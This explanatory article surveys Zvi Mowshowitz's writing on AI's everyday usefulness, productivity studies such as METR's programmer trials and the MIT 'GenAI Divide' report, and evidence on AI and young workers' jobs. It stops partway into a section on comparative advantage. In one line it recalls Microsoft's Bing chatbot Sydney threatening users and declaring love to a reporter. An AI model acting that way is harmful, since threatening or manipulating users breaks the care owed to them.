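# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI's practical usefulness, jobs and economic growth

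## What does Mowshowitz mean by "mundane utility", and how does the blog follow it?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who studied mathematics rather than economics. He follows AI news and research full time and condenses it into long weekly posts on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. According to *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview recorded in February 2024 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he did the same for the COVID-19 pandemic, and before that he ran a healthcare startup, traded at Jane Street Capital and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally.

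"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for the ordinary practical value people get from AI, such as when it helps them write a program faster, summarises a contract or answers a question. He contrasts it with AI's power to transform or endanger the world, the subject he cares about most.

### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest documented use of the term is in *AI #1*, the first of Mowshowitz's weekly posts, which covers a week in February 2023 when Microsoft had just put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, had threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter, and most of the post is about that. Under the heading "Mundane Utility", he instead asked whether chat would replace the search box. He liked that a chatbot keeps track of earlier questions, but he thought that full sentences take longer to read than a list of results,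 advertising fits in badly, and websites lose their visitors. He also cited a report that 7 of 15 answers about recent news contained errors. He could live with an occasional outburst, since the user can restart the chat. Invented facts bothered him much more, because a user then has to check everything.

The phrase also turns up there in passing. Microsoft had reacted to the bad publicity by stopping the chatbot from talking about itself, and Mowshowitz thought this would spoil people's fun but "shouldn't interfere with mundane utility". A new limit of five messages per chat was another matter, because it would get in the way of real research. He never defines the term, as a writer coining one usually would, so it may well be older than the post. By mid-2023 the heading had its present wording, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", in *AI 25 Inflection Point*. (A language model is the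 kind of AI system behind a chatbot.)

Mowshowitz distinguishes mundane utility from AI's capabilities most clearly when AI does something spectacular. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and the economist Robin Hanson asked how much the average solution was worth to society. In *AI #170*, Mowshowitz called this the wrong question. He thought the proofs mattered as evidence of what AI can do now and will do later, "not primarily mundane utility". (He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude anyway, and it estimated an average of roughly $1 million to $10 million.) As he uses the term, AI can become much more capable in a week without becoming much more useful in practice.

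Mowshowitz also uses "mundane" to describe harms. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he applies it to worries about employment, discrimination and civil liberties, as opposed to the worry that AI will kill everyone. He wants people to work on both.

### The weekly post

*AI #170*, from late May 2026, is a typical weekly post. Its contents list has 33 headings (the one in *AI #143*, from November 2025, has 41). Many recur from week to week, and each is followed by a few words on the news. Under the headings, Mowshowitz quotes or links to news items and comments on each in anything from one word to several paragraphs. Three of the headings directly concern usefulness and work.

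The section "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" comes first, followed that week by the words "Unleash auto mode", which recommend a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Mowshowitz then mentions a lawyer who had given up on AI because it invented facts but has come round to a newer model, judges who use a program to draft tentative rulings, and Hanson's description of language models as research assistants that few professors ever get. He also reports Google's claim that its AI agents built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt, which ran to thousands of lines, and immediately adds that two outside investigators, Kapoor and Narayanan, found the claim to be mostly puffery with a grain of truth.

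Its counterpart is "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", with the gloss "It is forbidden, thus not allowed". That week the entries included Anthropic's refusal to serve users under 18, a near-total ban on AI in work for credit at Berkeley's law school, and a programmer's complaint that bug reports users had passed through a chatbot were long, confident and mostly wrong. These failures differ in kind, since a better model might diagnose the bug correctly but would not lift the law school's ban. In *AI #143* the same heading also covers a service that writes objections to other people's building applications, under the label "the opposite of utility". The service gives customers what they paid for but harms their neighbours, so a tally of satisfied users would count it as a success.

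Mowshowitz covers layoffs, labour-market studies and economists' opinions under the heading "They Took Our Jobs". His May 2026 description of the section, "If they did it would be fine, right? We'd be rich", is a dig at the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had called the loss of all jobs to AI a rich man's problem. Under the same heading, he discusses a study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Shindler of why firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were giving a smaller share of new jobs to junior workers. They compared two explanations, working from home and exposure to generative AI (roughly, how much of a job's work AI can do or speed up). A large increase in either one, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of working from home remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

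Mowshowitz quotes the abstract and then objects. The two measures have a correlation of 0.77, because jobs that people can do from home are largely jobs that AI can help with. The timing fits AI better, and junior hiring also fell in places where few people work from home. He guesses that exposure to home working partly stands in for *future* exposure to AI, which employers can judge better than the researchers can with backward-looking measures. The correlation is a real problem, but it doesn't invalidate the paper. In a simple regression with two causes, it widens the margins of error by a bit more than half, which makes it as hard to show that AI caused the fall in junior hiring as to show that it didn't. His guess about employers is interesting, but he offers no test of it.

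### What the format is good and bad at

The blog covers all this within days of the events. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he spends six or seven hours on AI on an average working day, and few readers could keep up with all of the same court practice, software, hiring data and school policy. He also corrects himself quickly, as when he opened *AI #170* by admitting that he had misread the Pope's new encyclical on AI, published earlier the same week. Because the blog has a regular place for failures as well as successes, he has to look for failures even in a week when the news is all good.

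We can't tell from the blog's items how common any experience is. The lawyer who came round is one case, and we don't know how many others tried the same model and gave up. Many of the items come from people who write about AI online, a group that includes a lot of programmers, founders and economists. Mowshowitz has openly acknowledged the gap between such people and everyone else. In early 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that most of the public still hadn't tried GPT-4, then the leading model, and that his own work was so unusual that AI would help him much less than it would help an average office worker.

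Writing quickly also leads Mowshowitz to present some guesses as facts. When Microsoft cancelled its staff's licences for Claude Code, he wrote that the company was protecting its own rival product and wanted to fool investors about its expenses. The reporting he quotes supports the claim about the rival product but contains nothing about investors. He had warned readers in the first post that he was "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else" and that writing fast left little time for experts to check his drafts.

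Mowshowitz's views on jobs and growth are hard to summarize because they are scattered across more than three years of comments on other people's claims, he rarely sums them up himself, and the AI he was describing kept changing. Readers can't infer what he thinks of a 2026 model from what he wrote about Bing's errors in 2023.

### Why he welcomes a technology he fears

Mowshowitz thinks that AI above a certain level of capability could rapidly create still more capable AI, and that almost all the possible outcomes would be very bad. "All the humans would die," he told 80,000 Hours. Even so, he pays for AI, recommends it, and says in *AI #170* that he would want his children using Claude freely by age 13 at the latest.

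The two attitudes are consistent because he locates the danger in systems that companies have yet to build. In the same interview, he wanted regulation to concentrate on the training of very large new models. He thought some safety advocates had made a very big mistake by proposing limits so low that OpenAI would in effect have had to delete GPT-4. In his career advice, he urged people not to join the few hundred or low thousands who push the frontier forward. He objected much less to building things with AI elsewhere, which he said contributes "orders of magnitude less" to the problem. He described plans to use AI for mundane utility inside the US government as unrelated to safety and "a very good thing to see", since a more efficient government can do more. He states the position most briefly in *AI #143*, commenting on another writer's division of AI into tools, minds and weapons: "While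 they remain 'mere' tools, use them."

He also wants people to be better off because he thinks it would help them reason about AI. He told 80,000 Hours that people who constantly fear for their livelihood have no room to think, but that with some breathing room in the present and a future worth defending, "they will think much more reasonably about artificial intelligence". He was talking about prosperity in general, and his own projects include housing and shipping law, but prosperity from AI would presumably have the same effect. This view puts him outside the usual camps. *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), an episode of the economics podcast EconTalk, covers his theory that the debate over extinction is shallow because people assume that everyone must be either for technological progress or against it.

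One objection is that useful products pay for dangerous ones. Mowshowitz mentioned to 80,000 Hours the stricter view that nobody should build AI products at all, "because it only encourages the bastards". He doesn't hold that view, but he finds it highly reasonable. The objection has more force now than it had in 2024. In *AI #170*, he attributes the AI companies' enormous spending on computing power to overwhelming demand, and that computing power is used to train the next models as well as run the current ones. His point about orders of magnitude, which he made about jobs rather than purchases, works well enough for one person deciding whether to buy a subscription, but not for all the customers together.

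Mowshowitz has at least applied the distinction to himself. In 2023 he believed he knew some fairly easy ways to make chatbots invent fewer facts. He didn't share them, reasoning that they would speed up AI if they worked and were useless otherwise.

### From usefulness to economics

A tool can greatly help the person using it without showing up in any national statistic, and arguments about AI and the economy often go wrong when they move from one to the other.

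*Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage increase after allowing for inflation. *Productivity* means output per hour worked. Output equals hours worked times output per hour, so the growth rates roughly add up. If hours grow by 0.5% and productivity by 2%, GDP grows by about 2.5%. AI could raise productivity while reducing the hours that employers want to pay for. It can also provide value that GDP doesn't count. For example, a free chatbot that helps someone understand a medical letter provides mundane utility without raising GDP.

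*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use, which can lag years behind its capabilities. If an AI tool cuts the time for certain tasks by 20%, those tasks make up 10% of all working hours, and half the people who do them adopt the tool, the economy saves 1% of its working hours (20% × 10% × 50%). An enthusiast who reports a 20% gain and a statistician who finds 1% are both right. The 1% would double if the other half of the workers adopted the tool, even if the tool itself didn't improve.

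*Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a worker, and *augmentation* means that it helps a worker do the task. The same program can do both. A judge who gets a draft ruling from AI still decides the case, so the AI augments the judge's work. But if a clerk used to write the drafts, the AI has automated that part of the clerk's work. Whether the clerk keeps the job depends on what else there is for the clerk to do, and a reader can't tell that from a measure of exposure to AI.

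Mowshowitz's reply to Tabarrok shows why the time horizon matters. He accepts that a world in which AI did all the work would be enormously rich, provided that humans are still alive and control the resources, but he adds that the wealth might not reach the people who need it. A claim about lawyers in 2026 doesn't need those conditions. So he separates three questions: how useful AI is to people today, what happens to jobs while AI can do many tasks but still falls well short of doing everything, and how fast the economy could grow if AI became far more capable.

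## How useful does he think AI is, and how does he answer hype and dismissal?

By 2025 Mowshowitz thought AI was already very useful to people who had learned to use it, that companies were getting only a small part of the possible benefit, and that both would improve quickly. He made the case at length in a post of 26 August 2025. OpenAI had released its model GPT-5 earlier that month, to widespread disappointment, and newspapers were reporting a study linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the headline that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Nvidia's shares fell by 3.5%, and at least one journalist blamed the study. Mowshowitz thought the study was weak and that GPT-5 was an incremental improvement with a botched launch. He didn't think either showed that AI was stalling.

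### The 95% study

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), written by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues, opens with the claim that companies have invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". The team reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, held 52 interviews and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The famous 95% figure mostly concerns custom tools fitted to a company's own processes, rather than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

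80,000 Hours broke the number down. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had investigated custom tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. So 80% never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did succeeded. Success meant a "marked and sustained" impact within six months, which is a high bar for new business software. The journalists got this wrong, but Challapally's team made the mistake easy by applying the 5% to organisations in one place, to pilots in another, and to custom tools that reach production in a third.

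Mowshowitz starts with findings from the report that got less attention. Over 80% of organisations had explored or piloted general tools like ChatGPT, and nearly 40% reported deploying them. He joked that employees at the other 60% "presumably have some news". Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives the figure as over 90% of *staff*, a much stronger claim. On either version, a company can report no return from its AI project even though its employees regularly use chatbots.

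Mowshowitz mainly objects to the phrase "zero return", which meant no measurable effect on profit and loss. If a company doubles its programmers' productivity, the gain is real, but its accounts won't show how much profit resulted. He also thinks the standard would do harm, because managers who have to prove a return will avoid back-office projects, where the report finds the best returns. He is right that the 95% figure is not the share of projects that were useless. But his argument doesn't show that any of the projects in that 95% were useful, and a manager who can't find a gain after six months has some reason to doubt there was one.

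Mowshowitz was baffled by the report's warning that companies had to choose their suppliers soon, before they were locked in. He argued that switching gets easier as AI improves, because a new system can learn the old one's job, and programmers can often swap the model behind a piece of software by changing one to three lines of code. Wiblin offers the likely explanation that the people who wrote the report were all developing or selling the kind of tool it recommends.

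Mowshowitz also misread the claim that tools built in-house "fail twice as often" as bought ones. He inferred that bought tools must succeed more than half the time, since half of a 95% failure rate is 47.5%. A reader checked and found that the claim compared deployment rates, which were about 33% for in-house tools and 67% for bought ones. The 67% figure supports his conclusion, but only by luck. And if a third of in-house tools are deployed, it's hard to see how only 5% of custom tools reach production.

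He concluded that the team had assumed AI would never improve. That criticism is fair for their advice about suppliers but less so for their survey, which describes what companies had done by mid-2025 and doesn't depend on a forecast. A bigger problem is that the survey conflicts with other evidence. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compared it with an October 2025 report from the Wharton business school, which found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Companies can't have changed that much in two or three months, so the two reports must have measured different things.

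### The developers who felt faster than they were

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had published a far better study that July. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's early 2025 models. Because the tasks were assigned randomly, any difference in average time too large to be chance must come from the AI.

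Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

Mowshowitz accepted the result and praised METR for publishing something so unexpected. He attributed it partly to the programmers' lack of practice with such tools and partly to the kind of project, which he considered close to the worst case for AI because the programmers have years of knowledge about the code that the model lacks. He quoted Emmett Shear, a technology executive, who went much further and accused METR of something like gross negligence for ignoring how long the tools take to master. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the learning curve is steep, the programmers should have improved rapidly during the trial, and there was little sign that they had.

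Lack of practice does seem to explain some of it. One participant said afterwards that he had lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of his project's conventions. He said he could have prevented many of them with standing instructions, but had been too lazy to write any.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

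METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. It is also hard to time people who start an AI agent on one task and then work on another.

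*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving, and the highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%. The gains were modest even in the most favourable parts of the data, but the data leave out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

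Self-reports are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and to produce work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much, but METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, measured a slowdown. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the mismatch is still a reason to discount the self-reports. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Together, the evidence suggests that AI was speeding up programmers by early 2026, as Mowshowitz would expect, but nobody has a good measurement of how much.

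The first trial also weakens the argument in his August post. There he repeats figures from the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that two in three doctors consult AI and about eight in ten programmers use it to help them code. Mowshowitz says such uses cost remarkably little and bring "much larger productivity gains". But surveys of use can't establish that. METR's 16 programmers would have said that they used AI and that it helped, yet they were slower with it. In the same post he calls it sensible for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to fire engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools. He may have been right about where the tools were heading, but in the best experiment available at the time they had slowed programmers down, and he doesn't mention it.

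### His doubts about the enthusiasts

Mowshowitz is often just as hard on people who promise too much. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz said at the time that he would bet against it. In September he judged the prediction "definitively false", estimating that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that goes into production. He also faulted himself for hedging too much on an easy call.

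That same month he disputed a prediction by the investor and podcaster Jason Calacanis that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense" unless superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at essentially everything) arrived first, because technology doesn't spread that fast. He also noticed that when someone offered to bet against Calacanis, Calacanis started talking about 2035.

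Mowshowitz said that OpenAI had oversold GPT-5. But in *GPT-5*, a post from August 2025, he also complained that people in Washington were deciding that the model was a failure and that AI would not get much better. He thought people had forgotten how weak the original GPT-4 was, because OpenAI had released so many intermediate models since then that nobody saw one big jump.

He thinks Amodei's prediction failed because the models of the time weren't ready to write that much code, and because even models that were ready would not have spread so quickly. He guesses that Amodei misjudged the speed of adoption more than the capabilities. Readers of the MIT report made a different mistake when they took slow adoption as a sign of weak technology.

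### Why companies get so little out of it

His favourite explanation is that companies look for existing tasks that AI could take over and leave everything else unchanged. He quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who points out that electricity and the internet brought gains only once managers had organised whole factories and businesses around them. Mowshowitz expects this to happen faster with AI, partly because AI will increasingly be able to suggest how to use it. A reader of the August post applied the same idea to the gap between bought and in-house tools. The reader argued that when a company buys a tool, its executives have usually ordered a change and set aside a budget, whereas an in-house pilot is often a middle manager's attempt to persuade them.

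Workplace rules can also limit people's experience with AI models. In *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, on a type of person Kasten keeps meeting in government and business. Their employer bars a particular model for regulatory reasons, so they use a different one at home and never get much experience with the first. These people may have strong opinions about AI based on whichever model they happened to start with.

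Mowshowitz also blames users for not making an effort. The MIT report quotes a lawyer who likes ChatGPT for first drafts but not for sensitive contracts, because it doesn't remember clients' preferences or learn from earlier edits. Mowshowitz asks how ChatGPT could possibly know those preferences, and whether the lawyer keeps a file of them to give it. He says that people want AI to do everything "out of the box", and that in a few years it will.

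But he also blames the tools. Challapally's team had called it a myth that model quality was holding companies back, and said the real problem was that the tools don't learn or fit into workflows. Mowshowitz replied that the tools don't fit because they are "not yet good enough". His view is closer to the report's than his tone suggests, since the inability to learn is itself a shortcoming of the tools.

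Later evidence supports him on this. Fortune (2026) describes a separate MIT study that scored AI's work directly, so timid managers and bad rules can't account for the results. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits, models from late 2025 reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never rose above 50%, however long they had.

### Could "they are using it wrong" excuse anything?

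Mowshowitz's explanation for AI's mixed results could fit any outcome if he left it vague. Any bad result could be blamed on an old model, a poor prompt or a rigid company, and any good result credited to AI. The explanation is only useful if it makes predictions that could turn out false.

If people get disappointing results from AI because they lack practice, they should get better within weeks, and Mowshowitz himself noticed that METR's programmers hadn't. If the cause is that companies don't reorganise, those that do should outperform similar companies that have the same software. If the models are too weak, results should improve when the models do, even for people who have learned nothing new. METR's ten returning programmers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, which fits both the weak-model and lack-of-practice explanations, because they had newer tools and more practice.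 They were also choosing their tasks differently. An experiment could separate the causes by giving some people training and others a better model, but METR's wasn't designed to do that.

His own experience favours the explanation that the models were too weak. In 2024 he expected AI to do much less for him than for an ordinary office worker. By August 2025 he said the year's new models had made AI a lot more useful in practice, and that most of what he asked the stronger versions of GPT-5 would not have been worth asking the original GPT-4. He changed his main model several times that year. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said AI editing had finally become good enough, which it hadn't been at his previous appearance. By that May he was also recommending Claude Code's auto mode, which lets it do more without stopping to ask permission. He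 wrote about AI full time and tried every new model, so misuse presumably doesn't explain why he didn't find AI good enough to edit his posts until 2026.

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that "AI as normal technology" is the right way to think about AI's effects unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. On this rival view, slow and uneven gains are normal for a new technology. Mowshowitz agrees about much of the delay, but he thinks it is little evidence of how capable the next models will be, so weak results from companies in 2025 can't settle the disagreement.

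### Cowen on easy and hard projects

In early September 2025 Mowshowitz followed the August post with a survey of the evidence that AI was still progressing. The economist Tyler Cowen called the survey good in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025), and added that easy projects get done first. The best models already answer a wide range of everyday questions almost perfectly, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", so those answers can't get much better. Progress on hard problems, in biology for example, is steady and impressive, but it will take years to reach daily life because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow and many people resist even good vaccines. Cowen therefore predicted that people would complain, mostly wrongly, that AI is failing.

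Mowshowitz had made the first half of this argument in the September survey. He says there that people who ask simple things won't be much more satisfied with a more intelligent model, and that most people notice progress only when it affects what they use AI for. Cowen adds that the disappointment should last, because the successes come to seem ordinary and what remains is slow.

Programming fits neither of Cowen's groups. It was far from solved in 2025, yet users felt each improvement within months, so much so that METR struggled to find programmers who would do half their work without AI. A programmer can run new code immediately to see whether it works, and usually doesn't need a regulator's permission. Mowshowitz's own questions are another exception, because he began asking many of them only once a model could answer them. Cowen's division works much better for medicine, where a new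 drug has to go through years of trials however quickly AI finds it.

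## Does he think AI is taking people's jobs?

In August 2025 Mowshowitz thought AI was taking some people's jobs, but he wasn't sure it was reducing the number of jobs overall. In *Are They Starting To Take Our Jobs?* (2025), a post about young people's trouble finding work, he wrote that AI was "definitely" making it harder to find any given job and get hired for it, and "probably" reducing employment in the fields it can automate. He answered "maybe" to whether it had reduced total employment, because he thought AI should also be creating work in fields it can't automate yet.

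He was responding to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* (2025). Thompson had considered the debate settled in AI's favour until a new study made him reconsider. Mowshowitz thought it absurd that anyone had considered it settled, and summed up his own earlier position as "I am confused and you all are overconfident".

### Getting hired

Mowshowitz is most confident that automated applications are flooding the job market, most of all in software, and that matching people to jobs is "by all reports" getting harder. This is also the claim for which he has the least data, and he gives no figures. One reader who hires junior engineers gave some in a comment. A listing that would have drawn fewer than a hundred résumés a couple of years earlier now drew thousands, and 90% of the candidates the reader contacted never replied, up from under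 10%. The only source of candidates that still worked was friends of friends.

More applications don't have to mean fewer hires. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for 500 jobs (invented numbers). If each person sends 10 applications, employers get 20 per job. If AI lets each person send 200, employers get 400 per job, though the number of people and jobs is the same. But graduates without contacts lose out when employers can't read 400 applications and hire people they know instead.

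Some employers may also decide that hiring a junior isn't worth the trouble. The broken application process would then reduce junior employment, especially in software, and explain part of the decline that Mowshowitz attributes to automation. Payroll records can't separate the two causes because they don't show how people looked for work.

### The Stanford payroll study

Mowshowitz based his claim about automated fields on a study by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They compared employment in more and less AI-exposed occupations within each age group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

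Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of young software developers was down almost 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of young health aides was growing. Mowshowitz found this convincing, partly because payroll records cover millions of people, unlike the surveys behind earlier studies. He thought the change was "far too fast and targeted" to have other causes.

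A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using data up to June 2026 on a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They put the gap at 19%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13%, because the economists changed their method and the new figure doesn't adjust for what happened to each firm. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

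The update also indicates that the gap arose because firms were hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not because they were letting them go any faster than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, and young workers' employment had not fallen in the same way where people mostly use it for augmentation. Mowshowitz had already noticed this difference in the 2025 version of the study, but he expects more full automation over time.

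### Other explanations

When Mowshowitz wrote his post, the usual explanations other than AI were higher interest rates, delayed effects of the pandemic, and overhiring in 2021 and 2022. He answered them mainly by pointing to how suddenly and selectively the jobs had disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested several of these explanations. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. A gap of less than about twice its standard error could easily be chance.

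| What the comparison allows for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. The economists also found the gap when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring in the technology industry can't fully explain it. The pandemic is harder to rule out, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging then. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old relative position, and they later fell below it.

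The row on working from home is relevant to a dispute from May 2026, when Mowshowitz rejected a study that attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. When the Stanford economists accounted for remote work using that study's own measure, most of the gap remained. This supports his objection, though the earlier study measured the junior share of new jobs rather than young people's employment.

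Education is a much bigger problem for him. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college-educated workers, the gap is about half as large and might be due to chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They did find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours AI as the cause. But they don't claim to have proved it, and Mowshowitz's "far too fast and targeted" was too strong.

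The timing is also a problem, because young workers began to fall behind at the start of 2023, when language models were poor programmers and few firms had done much with them. AI could explain these early losses only if employers were looking ahead. Mowshowitz thinks they were, and in *AI #176 Part 1*, from July 2026, he attributes the early losses largely to firms not hiring "in places where the employee would have little future". A junior often costs more in supervision than they produce at first, and firms accept this because juniors become useful later. If a firm expects AI to be doing the later work, it has no reason to train anyone. That makes sense for 2026, but in early 2023 it would have required remarkable foresight from employers.

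Other evidence is mixed. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) describes a slowdown that also reached jobs AI hardly affects, such as teenagers' summer work. A weak economy would hurt anyone looking for a first job, but it doesn't explain why young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. Brookings contrasts the Stanford study with one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who used a government survey with a much smaller sample and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because people who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation.

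### Fewer jobs, or different jobs?

In his August post, Mowshowitz pointed out that a 13% relative decline doesn't mean there is less work. It could be an 11% fall in some fields and a 2% rise in other, larger ones.

Suppose an economy has 100 exposed jobs and 550 others (again, invented numbers). The exposed jobs fall by 11% to 89, and the others grow by 2% to 561. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 2%, there would be 102 of them, and 89 is about 13% less than 102. So exposed jobs have declined by about 13% in relative terms, even though the total number of jobs is still 650.

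The 2026 update has real figures for workers aged 22 to 25 that can replace the invented ones in his example. Employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, as in his example, and employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%, far more than he assumed. But the exposed occupations had 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, compared with 15% in the example. Of every 100 jobs that young workers had then, the 57 exposed ones became about 51 and the other 43 became about 47, a net loss of about two. The economists' exact figure is a decline of 1.9%.

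That loss is small and may not hold for the whole country, because exposed occupations are overrepresented among ADP's clients. At the same growth rates, young people's total employment would have risen if exposed occupations had made up less than about 48% of their jobs.

The economists found no sign of widespread job losses among workers of all ages. Total employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, cites similar findings by Bick and colleagues (2026), who tracked how quickly firms in the United States and Europe adopted AI and found no resulting fall in employment. Mowshowitz's "maybe" was therefore a sensible answer, but the data don't settle the question because nobody knows how many jobs there would have been without AI.

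By July 2026 he was leaning towards yes. In *AI #176 Part 1* he asked whether AI was already destroying more jobs than it created, and replied that "lived experience and anecdotes say yes, at least at entry level", while economists kept quoting statistics to say no. This is a weaker argument than the one he made in 2025, when he sided with the Stanford economists because their data were better. Anecdotes are an especially bad guide to the *net* effect, because a graduate whom no software firm will hire is likely to blame AI, while someone whose job exists because AI made a customer richer has no way of knowing it.

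His criticism of a study that pointed the other way was stronger. Ara Kharazian, working with the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs, found that among 21,000 American businesses, those adopting AI heavily increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years and their entry-level jobs by 12%. Kharazian announced that "we can finally say AI isn't killing jobs". Mowshowitz noted that spending about $33 per employee was enough to count as heavy adoption. He also replied that the adopters could be growing at the expense of other firms, an objection Brynjolfsson shared. That objection defeats Kharazian's conclusion, but neither critic showed that other firms had shrunk.

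### Shadow jobs

Mowshowitz expects people who lose work to AI to find other work for a while, because of what he calls shadow jobs, which would already exist if labor and capital didn't currently have better uses. The idea's earliest documented appearance is in the August 2025 post, but he had probably used the term before, since he introduces it there with "what I call".

In July 2026 Mowshowitz described work in general as expanding to fill the available time "with decreasing marginal returns". Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and could also teach piano, but parents in the same town would pay only $20 an hour for lessons. The bookkeeper has no reason to take the lower rate, so the lessons don't happen. If AI then takes over the bookkeeping, teaching becomes the bookkeeper's best option, which creates a new job. The parents may pay more than $20 if AI has also made them richer. But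 the next person to lose a job has to look for work that people wanted even less.

The process stops when AI can do the new jobs too. If parents are just as happy with an AI piano teacher, the bookkeeper can't switch to teaching piano, or to any other work that AI can do more cheaply. "Eventually we should expect unemployment," Mowshowitz wrote in 2025. He guessed, less confidently, that people below some threshold of skill would lose out sooner. He noticed that the Stanford charts begin at age 22, whereas similar charts would once have begun at 18 or younger.

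Some people may already be moving into shadow jobs. *AI #176 Part 1* quotes Katherine Dee, who says creative friends who were copywriters a year earlier are doing well in Waldorf teaching, woodworking and reiki. Mowshowitz isn't especially worried about such people as long as AI remains limited, since others will pay for individual and live experiences. The 10% growth in young people's jobs that are less exposed to AI also fits his account. But the Stanford figures don't show whether the people in those jobs would otherwise have been programmers, or whether the jobs exist only because programmers became available.

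History is the main reason to think that new work won't run out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that people kept their jobs and earned rising real wages through earlier waves of technology, because human abilities are so general. Mowshowitz accepts this history but thinks it depended on machines being unable to do the next job too. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't know whether the present patterns will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

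### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Another reason economists expect people to keep working is *comparative advantage*. Someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing whatever they are least bad at. This applies to AI because computing time used for one task can't also be used for another.

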